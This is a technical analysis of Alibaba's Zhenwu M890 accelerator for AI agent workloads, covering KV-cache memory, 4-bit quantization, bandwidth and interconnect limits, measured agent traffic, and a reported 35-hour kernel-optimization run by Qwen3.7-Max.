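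Without shared KV heads, the same context would take up 404 GB. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has less than a third of this Qwen model's parameters, but its cache is 1.7 times as large because it has eight KV heads.

Ignoring the sharing of keys and values between attention heads can inflate a cache estimate several times over. *Zhenwu M890*, a blog post about the chip, estimates 84 TB of cache for 32 users of a Llama-like model, each with a million tokens. That figure assumes separate keys and values for every head, though the post acknowledges that sharing would lower it. With the Llama's eight KV heads, the total is 10.5 TB, which would fill the memory of 73 M890s instead of 583.

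### What fits in 144 GB

At 8 bits, the 235 billion weights take up 235 GB plus the scaling factors. These add little, because Qwen, Alibaba's model team, uses blocks of 128 in its official 8-bit version. vLLM's planning figure is 240 GB. In MXFP4, the M890's 4-bit format, every 32 weights share an 8-bit scaling factor, so each weight takes 4.25 bits on average and the model about 125 GB. The chipmaker AMD's MXFP4 version, described in vLLM's guide, is slightly larger, at 126.8 GB, probably because a few parts of the model keep a wider format.

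The table gives the number of chips that can hold the weights and the memory left over for caches.

| Weights | 96 GB (810E, H20) | 141 GB (H200) | 144 GB (M890) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits, 240 GB | 4 chips, 144 GB left | 2 chips, 42 GB left | 2 chips, 48 GB left |
| 4 bits, 127 GB | 2 chips, 65 GB left | 1 chip, 14 GB left | 1 chip, 17 GB left |

The 8-bit weights would fit on three 96 GB 810E chips, but the usual way of splitting a model needs four because 64 attention heads do not divide evenly by three. The M890 has 50% more memory than the 810E, which halves the number of chips this model needs, from four to two. Each M890 also has 3 GB more memory than an H200, enough for about 16,000 more tokens of 16-bit cache.

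The 17 GB left on a single M890 would hold 89,000 tokens at 16 bits, almost exactly as many as fifty average agent steps add to a context. In practice there is less room, because the serving software needs working memory and keeps a reserve. On an AMD accelerator with 288 GB, vLLM reports at least 134 GB for the cache after loading the 4-bit model, so weights and cache together take up 261 GB. The M890 has half as much memory. If it can also use half as much for weights and cache, or 130.5 GB, that leaves less than 4 GB for the cache, enough for about 38,000 tokens at 8 bits. The median coding step in the developers' sessions described earlier had 119,000 tokens in the cache.

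One M890 can therefore run this model for short conversations, but a coding agent needs at least two. Two M890s have as much memory as the AMD accelerator and should have room for about 1.4 million tokens at 8 bits, enough for eleven sessions of median length.

The 8-bit weights leave less space. Qwen suggests four chips to run the 8-bit version at its full context of 262,144 tokens. Two M890s are 2.5 GB short of the memory required, since the weights and one full 16-bit cache need 290.5 GB and the two chips have 288 GB.

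### Models with smaller caches

Newer Qwen models need far less cache per token. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from 2026, has 60 layers, but only 15 use full attention, with 2 KV heads and a head dimension of 256, according to Qwen. Its cache therefore holds 15,360 numbers per token, or 31 kB at 16 bits. A context of 131,072 tokens needs 4.0 GB, less than a sixth of what the 2025 model needs.

The other 45 layers use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet. Each head in these layers keeps one fixed-size table of numbers. When a token arrives, the head looks up what the table currently returns for the token's key, adjusts the table to bring that result closer to the token's value, and lets older content fade. Across the whole model, these tables hold about 47 million numbers, or 0.1 GB at 16 bits, however long the session is.

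A table of fixed size can't keep every detail of a long text, so every fourth layer still has full attention and an ordinary cache. The tables also can't be rewound, because each update overwrites part of what was there. This doesn't affect an agent that only adds to the end of its context, but if the harness rewrites the history, the server has to restart from a saved copy of the tables or process the text again.

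These savings matter more than the differences in memory between accelerators. At 4.25 bits per weight, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B takes up 211 GB, and the 77 GB left on two M890s would hold about 18 contexts of 131,072 tokens, before subtracting the memory the software uses. The smaller 2025 model would leave room for only six. According to the article *Qwen3.5*, every major Chinese laboratory now has its own way of making attention more efficient. Vultr, a cloud provider, lists a later model, Qwen3.8 Flash Next, that combines Gated DeltaNet with sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

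An operator can use the saved space for more or longer sessions, so a large memory is still useful for agents. But the number of agents that fit on an M890 depends at least as much on the model as on the chip.

### The largest Qwen model

Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which Alibaba released in August 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Its KV cache is modest for a model of that size. Qwen lists full attention in 23 of the model's 92 layers, with 4 KV heads and a head dimension of 256, which comes to 94 kB per token at 16 bits, half the figure for the 235-billion-parameter model. The main difficulty is fitting the weights in memory. The table uses the file sizes in vLLM's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B*, converted to decimal terabytes.

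| Format | Weights | M890s needed for the weights alone | H200s in vLLM's layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 4.89 TB | 34 | 48 |
| 8 bits | 2.50 TB | 18 | 32 |
| 4 bits (MXFP4) | 1.59 TB | 12 | 16 |

The layouts in the last column need more chips because they allow for about 20% extra memory and use only chip counts that the work can be divided across. An M890 installation would need the same number of chips for each layout, since its extra 3 GB per chip is too little to eliminate a group of chips. The 810E would need 32 chips for the 4-bit version, twice as many as the M890.

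"4-bit" describes such files only loosely. NVIDIA's *Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B-NVFP4* (2026) compresses only some of the model's operations, and NVIDIA says this reduces memory use by a factor of about 2.5, rather than the factor of 4 expected from going from 16 bits to 4. At that ratio the weights take up nearly 2 TB and need 14 M890s. vLLM lists another 4-bit build at 1.45 TB, which would need 11.

Both of those builds use NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, in which 16 weights share a scaling factor instead of 32. A customer would have to convert them for the M890. The chip's choice of formats may also be narrow, since T-Head gave the V900 more types of scaling factor and more block sizes for MXFP8 and MXFP4, according to *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip*.

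### The limit on output speed

Because the chip reads the weights and the session's cache for every token, memory bandwidth limits decode speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of weights used + bytes of cache)

The Qwen models described here are mixtures of experts. Most of their weights are in blocks called experts, and in each layer a small router selects a few experts for each token. Qwen3-235B-A22B selects 8 of 128, so each token uses 22 billion of the 235 billion weights. All 235 billion must be in memory because the next token may use different experts. However, the chip reads only about 11.7 GB of 4-bit weights per token. A mixture of experts therefore needs a lot of memory compared with other models of the same speed, which suits a chip with 144 GB.

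Long contexts take away much of this advantage. An 8-bit cache of 131,072 tokens adds 12.6 GB to every step, more than the weights do, and halves the speed limit.

Serving several users at once also helps less than with an ordinary model, because different users' tokens need different experts. If the router chose at random, the share of experts that the chip reads in a step with *n* users would be 1 − (1 − 8/128)ⁿ, which is 6% for one user, 51% for eleven and 87% for 32. With eleven coding agents, each at the median context of 119,000 tokens, two M890s read about 66 GB of weights and 126 GB of cache in each step to produce eleven tokens.

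The limits below cover assumed memory bandwidths of 2 to 5 TB/s. The low end is the bandwidth of Nvidia's A100 with HBM2e memory, according to GPU Glossary, and the high end is roughly what six stacks of HBM3 can deliver. All figures are in tokens per second per user.

| Memory bandwidth per chip | Llama 70B, 16-bit, one chip | Qwen3-235B, 4-bit, one chip, short context | Qwen3-235B, 4-bit, one chip, 131,072 tokens | Eleven coding agents on two chips |
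|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TB/s | 14 | 171 | 82 | 21 |
| 3 TB/s | 21 | 257 | 123 | 31 |
| 4 TB/s | 29 | 342 | 165 | 42 |
| 5 TB/s | 36 | 428 | 206 | 52 |

The fourth column doesn't count the memory the software itself needs, and with that included, a context that long probably wouldn't fit on one chip. The last column is the most relevant to Alibaba's claim about agents. In a median coding step, an agent writes 214 tokens, which would take each of the eleven agents at least 5 seconds with memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s, or 10 seconds with 2 TB/s. Reading the step's 875 new tokens would take 0.3 to 0.6 seconds on the same two chips, if the M890 reaches the 300 to 600 teraFLOPS estimated earlier. Memory bandwidth therefore matters more to these agents than computing speed, as long as their caches stay in memory.

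Alibaba's press release puts the bandwidth of its 128-chip server at the scale of a petabyte per second, but this is too vague to supply the missing figure because it doesn't show what Alibaba counted. One petabyte per second divided among 128 chips is 7.8 TB/s each, well above what six stacks of HBM3 can deliver. The inter-chip links add up to only a tenth of a petabyte per second.

Real systems can run far below these limits, especially when a model is spread across many chips. vLLM reports 133 tokens a second for one user of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model on eight Nvidia Blackwell chips, which read 8 TB/s each. Each token uses 95 billion weights. If they all took 16 bits, the chips could read them 337 times a second, and most of the model's weights in this test took only 4 bits. Much of the time therefore evidently goes to something other than reading weights.

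Software can also produce more than one token per reading. In multi-token prediction, a small extra part of the model drafts the next few tokens, and the full model checks them all in one pass. With three drafted tokens, vLLM's figure rises from 133 to 304 tokens a second. The method suits a lightly loaded system. With one drafted token, speed rose by 3.4% for a single request but fell by 23% with 256 requests at once, because the chips were already busy and drafting displaced other work.

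For the same reasons, the speed of Alibaba's own service is weak evidence about the chip. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports 77.6 tokens a second for the hosted version of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model. Sixteen M890s, each reading 2 TB/s, could exceed that even if every weight they read took 16 bits, and Alibaba may not be running the service on M890s.

### Ports and switches

Alibaba's figure of 800 GB/s could mean that a chip sends 800 GB/s, or that it sends 400 and receives 400. One way to check is to compare it with the capacity of the ICN Switch 1.0, which Alibaba says has a total bandwidth of 25.6 terabits per second and can connect 64 accelerators at full bandwidth. ServerNews reports that each M890 has eight ports. Alibaba's launch texts do not describe the wiring, so any conclusion drawn from these figures is an inference.

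Makers of network switches usually count traffic in one direction, so a 25.6-terabit switch can send 25.6 terabits per second while receiving the same amount. If the M890's 800 GB/s counts both directions, each of its eight ports sends 50 GB/s, or 400 gigabits per second, and one switch can serve 64 ports. Eight switches, each connected to every chip by one port, would then link 64 M890s at full speed, which matches Alibaba's number.

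If each chip could send 800 GB/s, a port would need 800 gigabits per second in each direction. A switch could then serve only 32 ports, and eight switches would have half the capacity that 64 chips need. The capacity matches exactly if 800 GB/s is the sum of both directions, which is good evidence that it is. This assumes that ServerNews' port count is correct and that Alibaba counts the switch's bandwidth in the usual way. Nvidia's 900 GB/s for the H20 also counts both directions, so the two figures would be comparable.

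All three layouts of the 2.4-trillion-parameter model fit in the 64-chip group, since they need at most 48 chips. Larger groups need further connections, and *Zhenwu M890* raises the question of how traffic crosses the 64-chip group's boundary. TrendForce, citing Mydrivers, puts the delay in the 128-chip server in the hundreds of nanoseconds, compared with less than 150 nanoseconds between two linked chips.

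### Splitting one model across chips

Engineers have three main ways of dividing a model, and each places different demands on the links.

In tensor parallelism, every chip holds a slice of every layer, including some of the attention heads. The chips work on the same token at the same time, then add up their partial results, usually twice per layer. The 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen represents a token as 8,192 numbers, so at 16 bits per number, each addition combines 16 kB of results. With 92 layers, there are 184 additions per token.

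Sending 16 kB at 400 GB/s takes 41 nanoseconds, less than the reported delay of up to 150 nanoseconds before the data arrives. Doubling the bandwidth would save only about 20 nanoseconds, so decode depends more on delay than on bandwidth, as Ma and Patterson argue. Software also takes time to start and coordinate these small operations. vLLM's developers hope to raise single-user speed on the 8-bit model from 130 to 150 tokens a second by improving and merging such operations, including the additions between chips.

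Prefill is different because the chips process many tokens together. Rebuilding a lost cache of 120,000 tokens produces about 362 GB of results that must be added across the chips. With a common method for doing this on 16 chips, each chip sends nearly twice that amount, which takes 1.7 seconds at 400 GB/s. Multiplying by the model's weights would take 1.3 to 2.5 seconds at the M890's estimated FP8 speeds. Sending the data could therefore add almost as much time as the arithmetic takes, unless the software does both at once.

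Tensor parallelism can also waste memory. A model with four KV heads can divide its cache among four chips, but a split across eight needs two copies of every key and value, and a split across 16 needs four. In vLLM's guide, a test on eight chips had room for 25 requests of 262,144 tokens in 70 GiB, presumably the cache space on each chip. The formula gives a similar 72 GiB per chip for that load, assuming an 8-bit cache and two copies of every key and value.

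Expert parallelism avoids some of this overhead by placing whole experts on different chips. The chips send each token's numbers to the chips that hold its selected experts, then collect the results. One vLLM layout for 16 chips splits attention within groups of four, giving each chip one of the four KV heads, and spreads the experts over all 16. For the 4-bit model, vLLM reports up to 4,300 tokens a second per chip with expert parallelism, counting input and output, against 2,170 with tensor parallelism and the default exchange method. The guide attributes the gain to the layout and a faster exchange between chips. Both results are for Nvidia hardware, so they don't show how well T-Head's software handles the same traffic.

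The third method, pipeline parallelism, gives each chip a run of complete layers. A chip sends 16 kB per token to the next one and is then free to work on another request. This puts little load on the links, but it doesn't speed up a single user's request, because each token passes through the chips one after another. vLLM recommends it mainly for numbers of chips that the other methods can't use, such as 12.

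### Moving a cache

Operators sometimes need to move a session's cache from one accelerator to another, for example because they run prefill and decode on different chips or because a chip is full. The table gives the transfer time for the 25.2 GB cache of Qwen3-235B-A22B at 131,072 tokens.

| Inter-chip bandwidth | If the figure is for one direction | If it counts both directions |
|---|---|---|
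| 700 GB/s (810E) | 36 ms | 72 ms |
| 800 GB/s (M890) | 32 ms | 63 ms |
| 900 GB/s (H20) | 28 ms | 56 ms |

At 600 teraFLOPS, one M890 would need about 54 seconds to recompute the cache. Multiplying by the model's weights would take about 10 of those seconds, and attention, whose computation grows with the square of the context's length, would take the other 44. Moving the cache is several hundred times as fast, even under the lower interpretation of the M890's bandwidth figure.

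The M890 takes 9 milliseconds less than the 810E and 7 milliseconds more than the H20, which are small differences in a step that takes seconds. Once most of a session's cache is in place, even less data has to move, because the 875 new tokens of a median coding step add only 0.17 GB.

These times apply only to transfers between accelerators. A server that stores idle caches in its ordinary memory has to fetch them over the connection to its main processor rather than the 800 GB/s links. Over PCIe 5.0, a common standard that carries about 64 GB/s each way, fetching the same cache would take 0.4 seconds, which is still much faster than recomputing it.

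### Messages between agents

A thousand agents that each sent a 1,800-token text message every second would produce only 7 MB/s of traffic. That is less than a fifty-thousandth of what one M890 can send, even if the chip's 800 GB/s figure counts both directions. In Qwen3-235B-A22B, the keys and values for one such message take up 347 MB, about 48,000 times as much as its text.

The receiving agent takes much longer to process the message than the network takes to deliver it. Prefilling 1,800 tokens takes at least 0.13 seconds on one M890 at 600 teraFLOPS, and faster links would not shorten that time.

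Alibaba's argument that agents need fast links to coordinate is stronger if the agents share caches instead of text. A coding agent might start several helpers that all need the 100,000 tokens it has already read. If the helpers run the same model as the coding agent and their prompts begin with exactly the same text, the server can copy the 19 GB cache to another M890 in about 50 milliseconds, and the helpers can start without reading the text again. A helper with a different model or opening text can't use the copy, because its keys and values would be different.

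## What measurements of agent workloads show

Alibaba's case for the M890 starts from the premise that agents need a large working memory. Researchers have since measured real agent traffic and run agents under controlled conditions, but none of their studies concerns the M890. The experiments ran on hardware from Nvidia and other companies, and the traffic records don't name the chips that served the requests. The studies can show whether agents need what the M890 offers, but not how well the chip provides it.

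### Alibaba's traffic before and after agents

Two studies of Alibaba's cloud, by researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Alibaba, allow a rough comparison. *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) covers two weeks of requests, from December 2024 and February 2025. Some came from people using chatbots and similar services, others from business customers' programs. The requests were short, averaging 973 tokens in the first turn of a conversation and 5,953 in later turns, counting input and output. With an unlimited cache, the servers could have reused 62% of the keys and values in the chatbot traffic and 54% in the business traffic.

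This traffic needed only moderate cache memory. For the chatbots, which ran the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, an ideal cache was about four times the size of the accelerator memory the model left free. A server's ordinary memory could supply that. The business traffic needed less cache memory than the accelerators already had.

*SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses records from two peak hours on 29 May 2026 on two clusters that serve only a commercial coding agent. An unlimited cache could have supplied more than 80% of the input. Going from 62% to 80% roughly halves the input that the server still has to compute, from 38% to 20%, so losing a cache adds more computation for an agent than for a chatbot.

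About two-thirds of the reuse came from earlier steps of the same session. Another 18 to 20% came from system prompts, the fixed instructions that agent software sends at the start of every session. About 90% of all reuse happened within about 100 seconds, so a coding agent's cache is most useful in the first minute or two after each step.

### Long inputs and repeated context

*Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest record, more than 121 million model calls from four Microsoft office services. One of them, Deep Research, answers a question through a long series of model calls and searches. It made 17 million calls in 691,000 sessions over eight days. Its median context grew from 9,764 tokens at the first call to 41,045 at the eleventh and 68,118 at the thirtieth, though in 91% of sessions with several calls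 the context shrank at least once, possibly through compaction. Coding agents carry more context. Zhu and colleagues recorded a median of 119,000 cached tokens per step.

The table compares Microsoft's services with those Claude Code and Codex sessions. Its reuse figures are what the servers achieved, whereas the Alibaba figures above assume an unlimited cache.

| Workload | Input tokens per output token | Share of input reused |
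|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Enterprise Chat | about 100 | 27% |
| Microsoft Enterprise Assistant | about 100 | 51% |
| Microsoft Deep Research | 52 | 80% |
| Microsoft Coding Agent | 357 | 50% |
| Claude Code and Codex | 294 | 96% |

In Microsoft's data, reuse separates the agents from the chat service better than the ratio of input to output does. The chat service, which also calls tools but in much shorter loops, has a higher ratio than Deep Research, so a high ratio alone does not identify an agent. Tiwari and colleagues found a larger difference when they compared a coding agent with plain chatbots. Without caching, the agent's ratio of tokens read to tokens written would be about 21 times as high.

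Reuse also depends on how the operator runs the servers, which may explain part of the gap between the two coding rows. Microsoft's coding figure also uses a different accounting method. The servers reused 89% of the context on average when consecutive Deep Research calls stayed on one deployment of a model, but only 29% when the next call went to another deployment of the same model in the same region. More memory on each chip would not have helped, because the missing context was cached on the other deployment. *TokTier* (2026) reports 94.2% for a public set of sessions in which a coding agent worked on its own, so the 96% is not unique to one group of developers.

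In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) ran several agent designs on question answering, web shopping, mathematics and programming, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single Nvidia A100. Turning on cache reuse raised the peak rate of completed requests 5.62-fold for a standard tool-using agent, but only 1.03-fold for a chatbot. The tool-using agents also needed, on average, 3.0 times as much cache memory per request as a model that reasoned in one pass.

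That multiple supports Alibaba's premise, but the absolute amounts were small. On the question-answering tasks, the input grew from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or 4,000, which take up about half a gigabyte of memory on that model. An agent needs a very large memory only when its context is long, its model stores a lot of data per token, or many agents share the chip.

### Time spent waiting for tools

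In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, the model accounted for 69% of the time a request took and tools for 30%. When requests ran one at a time, the accelerator was idle for up to 54.5% of the request time. In the developers' sessions, tools took about 60% of the time between a request and its answer. The median tool call in those sessions lasted 0.3 seconds, but the 4% of calls that lasted more than a minute made up 85% of all tool time.

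*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten agent applications and found that in five of them, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. A faster accelerator would leave much of the waiting time in those five unchanged. The paper also found that the sandbox, the isolated environment in which an agent runs its code, could need up to 28 GB of memory per session. The server supplies that memory, so the accelerator's memory holds only part of what an agent uses.

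The longest pauses occur while the agent waits for the user. In Deep Research, the median gap between model calls was 8.4 seconds, but one gap in a hundred lasted about 20 minutes or more. Gaps between a finished answer and the user's next message made up 7% of all gaps but 93% of the idle time. If a server kept each session's cache until the session ended, it would be running the model for only 5.6% of the time it held the cache.

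### Keep, move or discard

While an agent waits, the server can keep its KV cache in accelerator memory, move it to cheaper memory, or discard it and recompute it later. *TripleKV* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with an example in which agent A calls a tool and agent B then needs the same accelerator. If the server keeps A's cache there, A can resume immediately, but B has less memory. If the server moves the cache out and brings it back before A is due to return, A can still resume on time, but the memory reserved for it can delay B. If the server discards the cache and has no other copy, B gets the memory, but A has to repeat its prefill.

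Keeping a cache takes up memory that other sessions could use. Zhu and colleagues used the pauses in their data to estimate how much, assuming that a step reuses the whole cache if the pause is shorter than the server's time limit and none of it otherwise.

| Time limit for an idle cache | Share of context reused | Memory for waiting sessions, relative to active ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 85.4% | 0.74 times |
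| 5 minutes | about 94% | about 1.9 times |
| 1 hour | 98.6% | 5.07 times |

Extending the cache time limit from five minutes to an hour takes about 2.7 times the memory and raises reuse by less than five percentage points. Returns also diminish in Microsoft's data. Keeping every Deep Research cache until its session ended would take 502 TB, if each model stored as much per token as a 70-billion-parameter Llama. That would fill the memory of about 3,500 M890s and leave no room for model weights. Discarding caches after an hour of inactivity cuts this to 141 TB, or about 980 chips, and raises the share of calls that must recompute their context from 4.1% to only 4.5%.

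Discarding cached data reduces throughput, as shown by tests in *SMetric*, which replayed Alibaba's coding traffic on 32 Nvidia H20s running a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the cache was stored only in accelerator memory, Alibaba's production scheduler, which favours chips that already hold a session's cache, reused cached results for 74% of the input and delivered 1,437 tokens a second within the researchers' latency targets. A scheduler that spread the work more evenly reused only 45% and delivered 920 tokens a second, 36% fewer.

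Moving caches did much better than discarding them. The researchers added a store in the servers' ordinary memory that every chip could reach, and tried a scheduler that ignored where caches were located. Only 9% of the input was cached in the local chip's memory, and most of the rest was fetched from the shared store, yet throughput was similar to the production scheduler's. Ignoring location reduced throughput more for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which puts more load on the shared store. Its peak throughput was 23% lower than with the researchers' own scheduler, under which 70% of the input was cached locally.

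*Idleness is Relative* (2026) estimates that reloading a long context is several times cheaper than recomputing it. Arya and colleagues estimate that reloading is better than recomputing once the connection exceeds about 1 GB/s. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama on an M890, the break-even speed would be about 0.7 to 1.4 GB/s if the chip delivers the estimated 300 to 600 teraFLOPS, ignoring the extra computation for attention. A PCIe 5.0 connection is at least 45 times faster than that break-even speed.

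A second store also reduces the work caused by evicting the wrong cache. As *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (2026) points out, a server with only accelerator memory must recompute that cache, but a server with a copy in ordinary memory only has to reload it. It is hard to guess which cache to evict because tool calls vary so much in length.

### When more HBM helps

Offloading can't replace HBM while the model is generating tokens for a session, because the chip has to read that session's cache for every token. Using the Llama layout again, Arya and colleagues estimate that a median Deep Research session needs 27.6 GB at its peak and that one in a hundred needs more than 87 GB. Extra HBM can let a given number of chips run more of these sessions at once, or run the largest ones when they otherwise wouldn't fit.

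HBM is also the better place for a cache during a short tool call. At 119,000 tokens, the Llama model's cache is 39 GB, and moving it one way over PCIe 5.0 takes 0.6 seconds. Half of the developers' tool calls finish in less time than that.

On a busy server, though, a cache can need to survive much longer than the tool takes to run. *EfficientAgent* (2026) replayed coding agents on eight H20s and found that queueing behind other agents stretched the median gap between one agent's turns to 9.0 seconds, 14 times the agent's own time between calls. During these gaps, other sessions' data pushed caches out. Quadrupling the store in ordinary memory, with the accelerators unchanged, cut the time to finish all the tasks by 39%.

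Arya and colleagues compared the remedies by replaying the busiest hour of the Deep Research workload with a tenth of the memory needed to hold every cache.

| Policy | Calls that recompute their context |
|---|---|
| Discard the least recently used cache | 62.9% |
| Discard with perfect knowledge of the next use | 31.1% |
| Four times the accelerator memory, discarding the least recently used | 13.4% |
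| Original memory, with waiting caches shrunk to 4 bits | 13.6% |
| Original memory plus twice as much ordinary memory for the 4-bit copies | 5.6% |

No policy could go below 5.4%, the share of calls that start a session in that hour. More HBM helps a lot when memory is tight, but shrinking the waiting caches helps almost as much as quadrupling the HBM, and adding cheap memory helps more. The replay favors the last two rows because it ignores the overhead of transfers and conversion and assumes that a 4-bit copy is as good as the original.

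Offloading to a server's ordinary memory works about as well as adding HBM when pauses are long, that memory is large and its connection to the chip isn't saturated. Otherwise, extra HBM is worth paying for. The M890's 48 GB advantage over the 810E is useful in either case, but it is small compared with a server's ordinary memory, which is typically 1 TB in a machine with eight H100s.

### Accuracy at four bits

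The third part of Alibaba's argument, low precision, depends on agents still working well with 4-bit numbers. There is good evidence that they do on short tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, reports that Nvidia's NVFP4 format lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points in a model with 375 billion parameters and by 1.1 points in one with 32 billion. The models' developers caution that these tests don't establish accuracy at the longest supported contexts.

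Results are worse on long agent tasks. *Mix-Quant* (2026) found that using NVFP4 for all of inference can substantially harm an agent's reasoning and decisions. Using NVFP4 only for prefill recovered much of the loss on reasoning and long-context tests. This speeds up prefill, but decode then needs larger weights, which gives up much of the saving in memory and bandwidth. The tests included Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the K2-Horizon results suggest that larger models may be harmed less.

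Activation precision may explain part of the disagreement. Arya and colleagues cite an evaluation of an 8-billion-parameter Llama with 4-bit weights, a 4-bit cache and 8-bit activations, which lost only 0.14 points on a long-context benchmark. The evaluation used single requests, so errors could not build up over many steps. Wider activations also slow the arithmetic. The K2-Horizon developers note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply at FP4 speed only if weights and activations both have four bits, and they accepted a loss of 0.74 points to get that speed. Using four bits for both therefore saves memory and speeds up arithmetic, but it has the weaker record on agent tasks.

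Small losses in agent performance are hard to detect. *Jet-QSparse* (2026) compiles four comparisons of NVFP4 with 16-bit numbers on software-engineering and command-line tasks, but does not treat them as proof that the two are equivalent. Two of the comparisons left out tasks that either version failed to complete, and the records for a third conflict about which arithmetic was used. Sample size is also a problem, because two runs of 500 tasks with success rates near 50% could easily differ by two or three percentage points by chance, which is more than the whole loss reported for K2-Horizon.

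Developers quantize the cache more cautiously than the weights. The long-context tests in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) use 4-bit expert weights with an 8-bit cache. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) describes a method for 4-bit caches, tested at 128,000 tokens and on tool use. The method corrects for rounding errors and keeps two of Kimi-K3's 24 cached layers at 8 bits.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns NVFP4 rather than the M890's MXFP4. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) reports an average accuracy gap of 10% between the formats and reduces it to less than 1% with two techniques. Unless T-Head's software uses similar techniques, NVFP4 results probably overstate the accuracy to expect from an M890.

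### How far this favours the M890

The measurements support the memory part of Alibaba's premise for coding and research agents with long contexts. They also support the low-precision part when weights are 4-bit and the cache is 8-bit, but they don't show whether it holds when all arithmetic is 4-bit.

The claim that agents need fast links to coordinate has less support. *SMetric* found that agents start helpers that share their context, but these can account for at most about 15% of the reuse in Alibaba's coding traffic. The test cluster moved caches between servers over 200-gigabit network connections, which carry 25 GB/s. That is a sixteenth of what an M890 can send if its 800 GB/s counts both directions.

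These measurements give no reason to prefer the M890 to another accelerator with as much memory. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama stored in MXFP4, an M890 can hold three median Deep Research sessions at their peak memory use, before subtracting the memory the software needs. An H200 can also hold three, an 810E two, and an accelerator with 288 GB nine.

Capacity also doesn't measure how quickly an agent gets its answer. In the Codex sessions, the median writing speed fell from about 74 tokens a second at 12,000 tokens of context to 55 at 185,000. Other causes may have contributed, but a growing cache should produce this kind of slowdown. How large the slowdown would be on an M890 depends on the chip's memory bandwidth, which is undisclosed.

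## An experiment run on the chip

The only detailed experiment published on an M890 timed attention, the operation that reads a model's KV cache. In May 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team had its new language model, Qwen3.7-Max, rewrite an attention kernel for the chip. The model worked for about 35 hours without human help, and its final version ran ten times as fast as the existing kernel. Alibaba presented the test as evidence that the model can work on a task for a long time. The test is also evidence about the chip, but weaker evidence than the tenfold speedup suggests.

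### The task

The kernel, Extend Attention, is part of the serving program SGLang. It relates new tokens to a cached prefix, the text the model has already processed. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7*, the Qwen team's own account, reports that the prefix in the test had up to about 32,000 tokens. That maximum is about a quarter of the median context in the developers' coding sessions. The test used multi-token prediction, so the kernel processed only a few new tokens at a time. Memory bandwidth is therefore the natural limit on its speed, as in ordinary decode.

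The model worked on a cloud instance with M890s. Its workspace contained a task description, SGLang's existing kernel and a script for evaluating new versions. It had no hardware documentation, no example kernels for the chip and no profiling data, which would have shown where the existing kernel spent its time. The Qwen team says the model had never encountered the chip in training.

The model wrote, compiled, measured and revised a kernel, fixing compilation errors and wrong results. It made 1,158 tool calls and evaluated kernels 432 times, about once every five minutes.

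The chip may have been more familiar to the model than this suggests. Alibaba Cloud's software notes for the 810E generation describe a compiler that accepts the C++ dialect of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. If the M890's compiler does too, the model could have applied what it had learned from public CUDA code.

### From a third of the speed to ten times

China AI Dispatch's *The Stack Completes* describes the run hour by hour. The last column converts each speed into a running time, with SGLang's kernel set to 100.

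| Point in the run | Speed relative to SGLang's kernel | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 0.33 times | 303 |
| After 2 hours | 2.58 times | 39 |
| After 5 hours | 5.37 times | 19 |
| Over the next 20 hours | 6.85 to 8.50 times | 15 to 12 |
| Hours 32 to 35 | 10.0 times | 10 |

Most of the saving came in the first five hours, but the remaining thirty nearly halved the running time again. The tenfold figure is a geometric mean over several workloads, so gains of 5 and 20 times on two workloads would average ten. The Qwen team did not publish the results for each workload.

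The team credits repeated redesigns of the kernel's structure. A typical redesign for this kind of kernel is to split the cached prefix. A simple version assigns each pairing of a request and a KV head to one core, which works through the whole prefix. With one request and four KV heads, as in Qwen3-235B-A22B, only four cores have work, and they can't read data fast enough to use the chip's full memory bandwidth. Splitting a prefix of 32,768 tokens into 32 pieces creates 128 jobs instead of four.

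The kernel then has to combine the pieces. Attention averages the earlier tokens' values with weights of e^*s*, where *s* measures how well a token's key matches the new token. If piece *i* returns the sum of its weights, *L*ᵢ, and the weighted sum of its values, *A*ᵢ, the result for *n* pieces is:

result = (*A*₁ + … + *A*ₙ) ÷ (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ)

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as processing the prefix in one go. Combining the pieces takes time, so using too many slows the kernel down.

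Engineers already split the cache into chunks on other chips. vLLM (2026) describes existing decode kernels that do this, and explains that using the same number of chunks for every request works badly when context lengths differ greatly. SGLang's kernel may have lacked such a split because SGLang's *Attention Backend* assigns the "extend" function to prefill, where thousands of new tokens usually keep all the cores busy. A kernel designed for prefill would probably do badly on this test on an Nvidia chip too, so some of the tenfold gain may be unrelated to the M890.

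### Other models on the same task

The Qwen team gave four other models the same task under the same conditions.

| Model | Developer | Speedup over SGLang's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 10.0 times |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | 7.3 times |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 5.0 times |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | 3.3 times |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | 1.1 times |

A session ended early if the model made no tool calls for five rounds in a row, so some models worked for less time than others. The team did not report how many attempts each model had, and another attempt could have changed the models' ranking.

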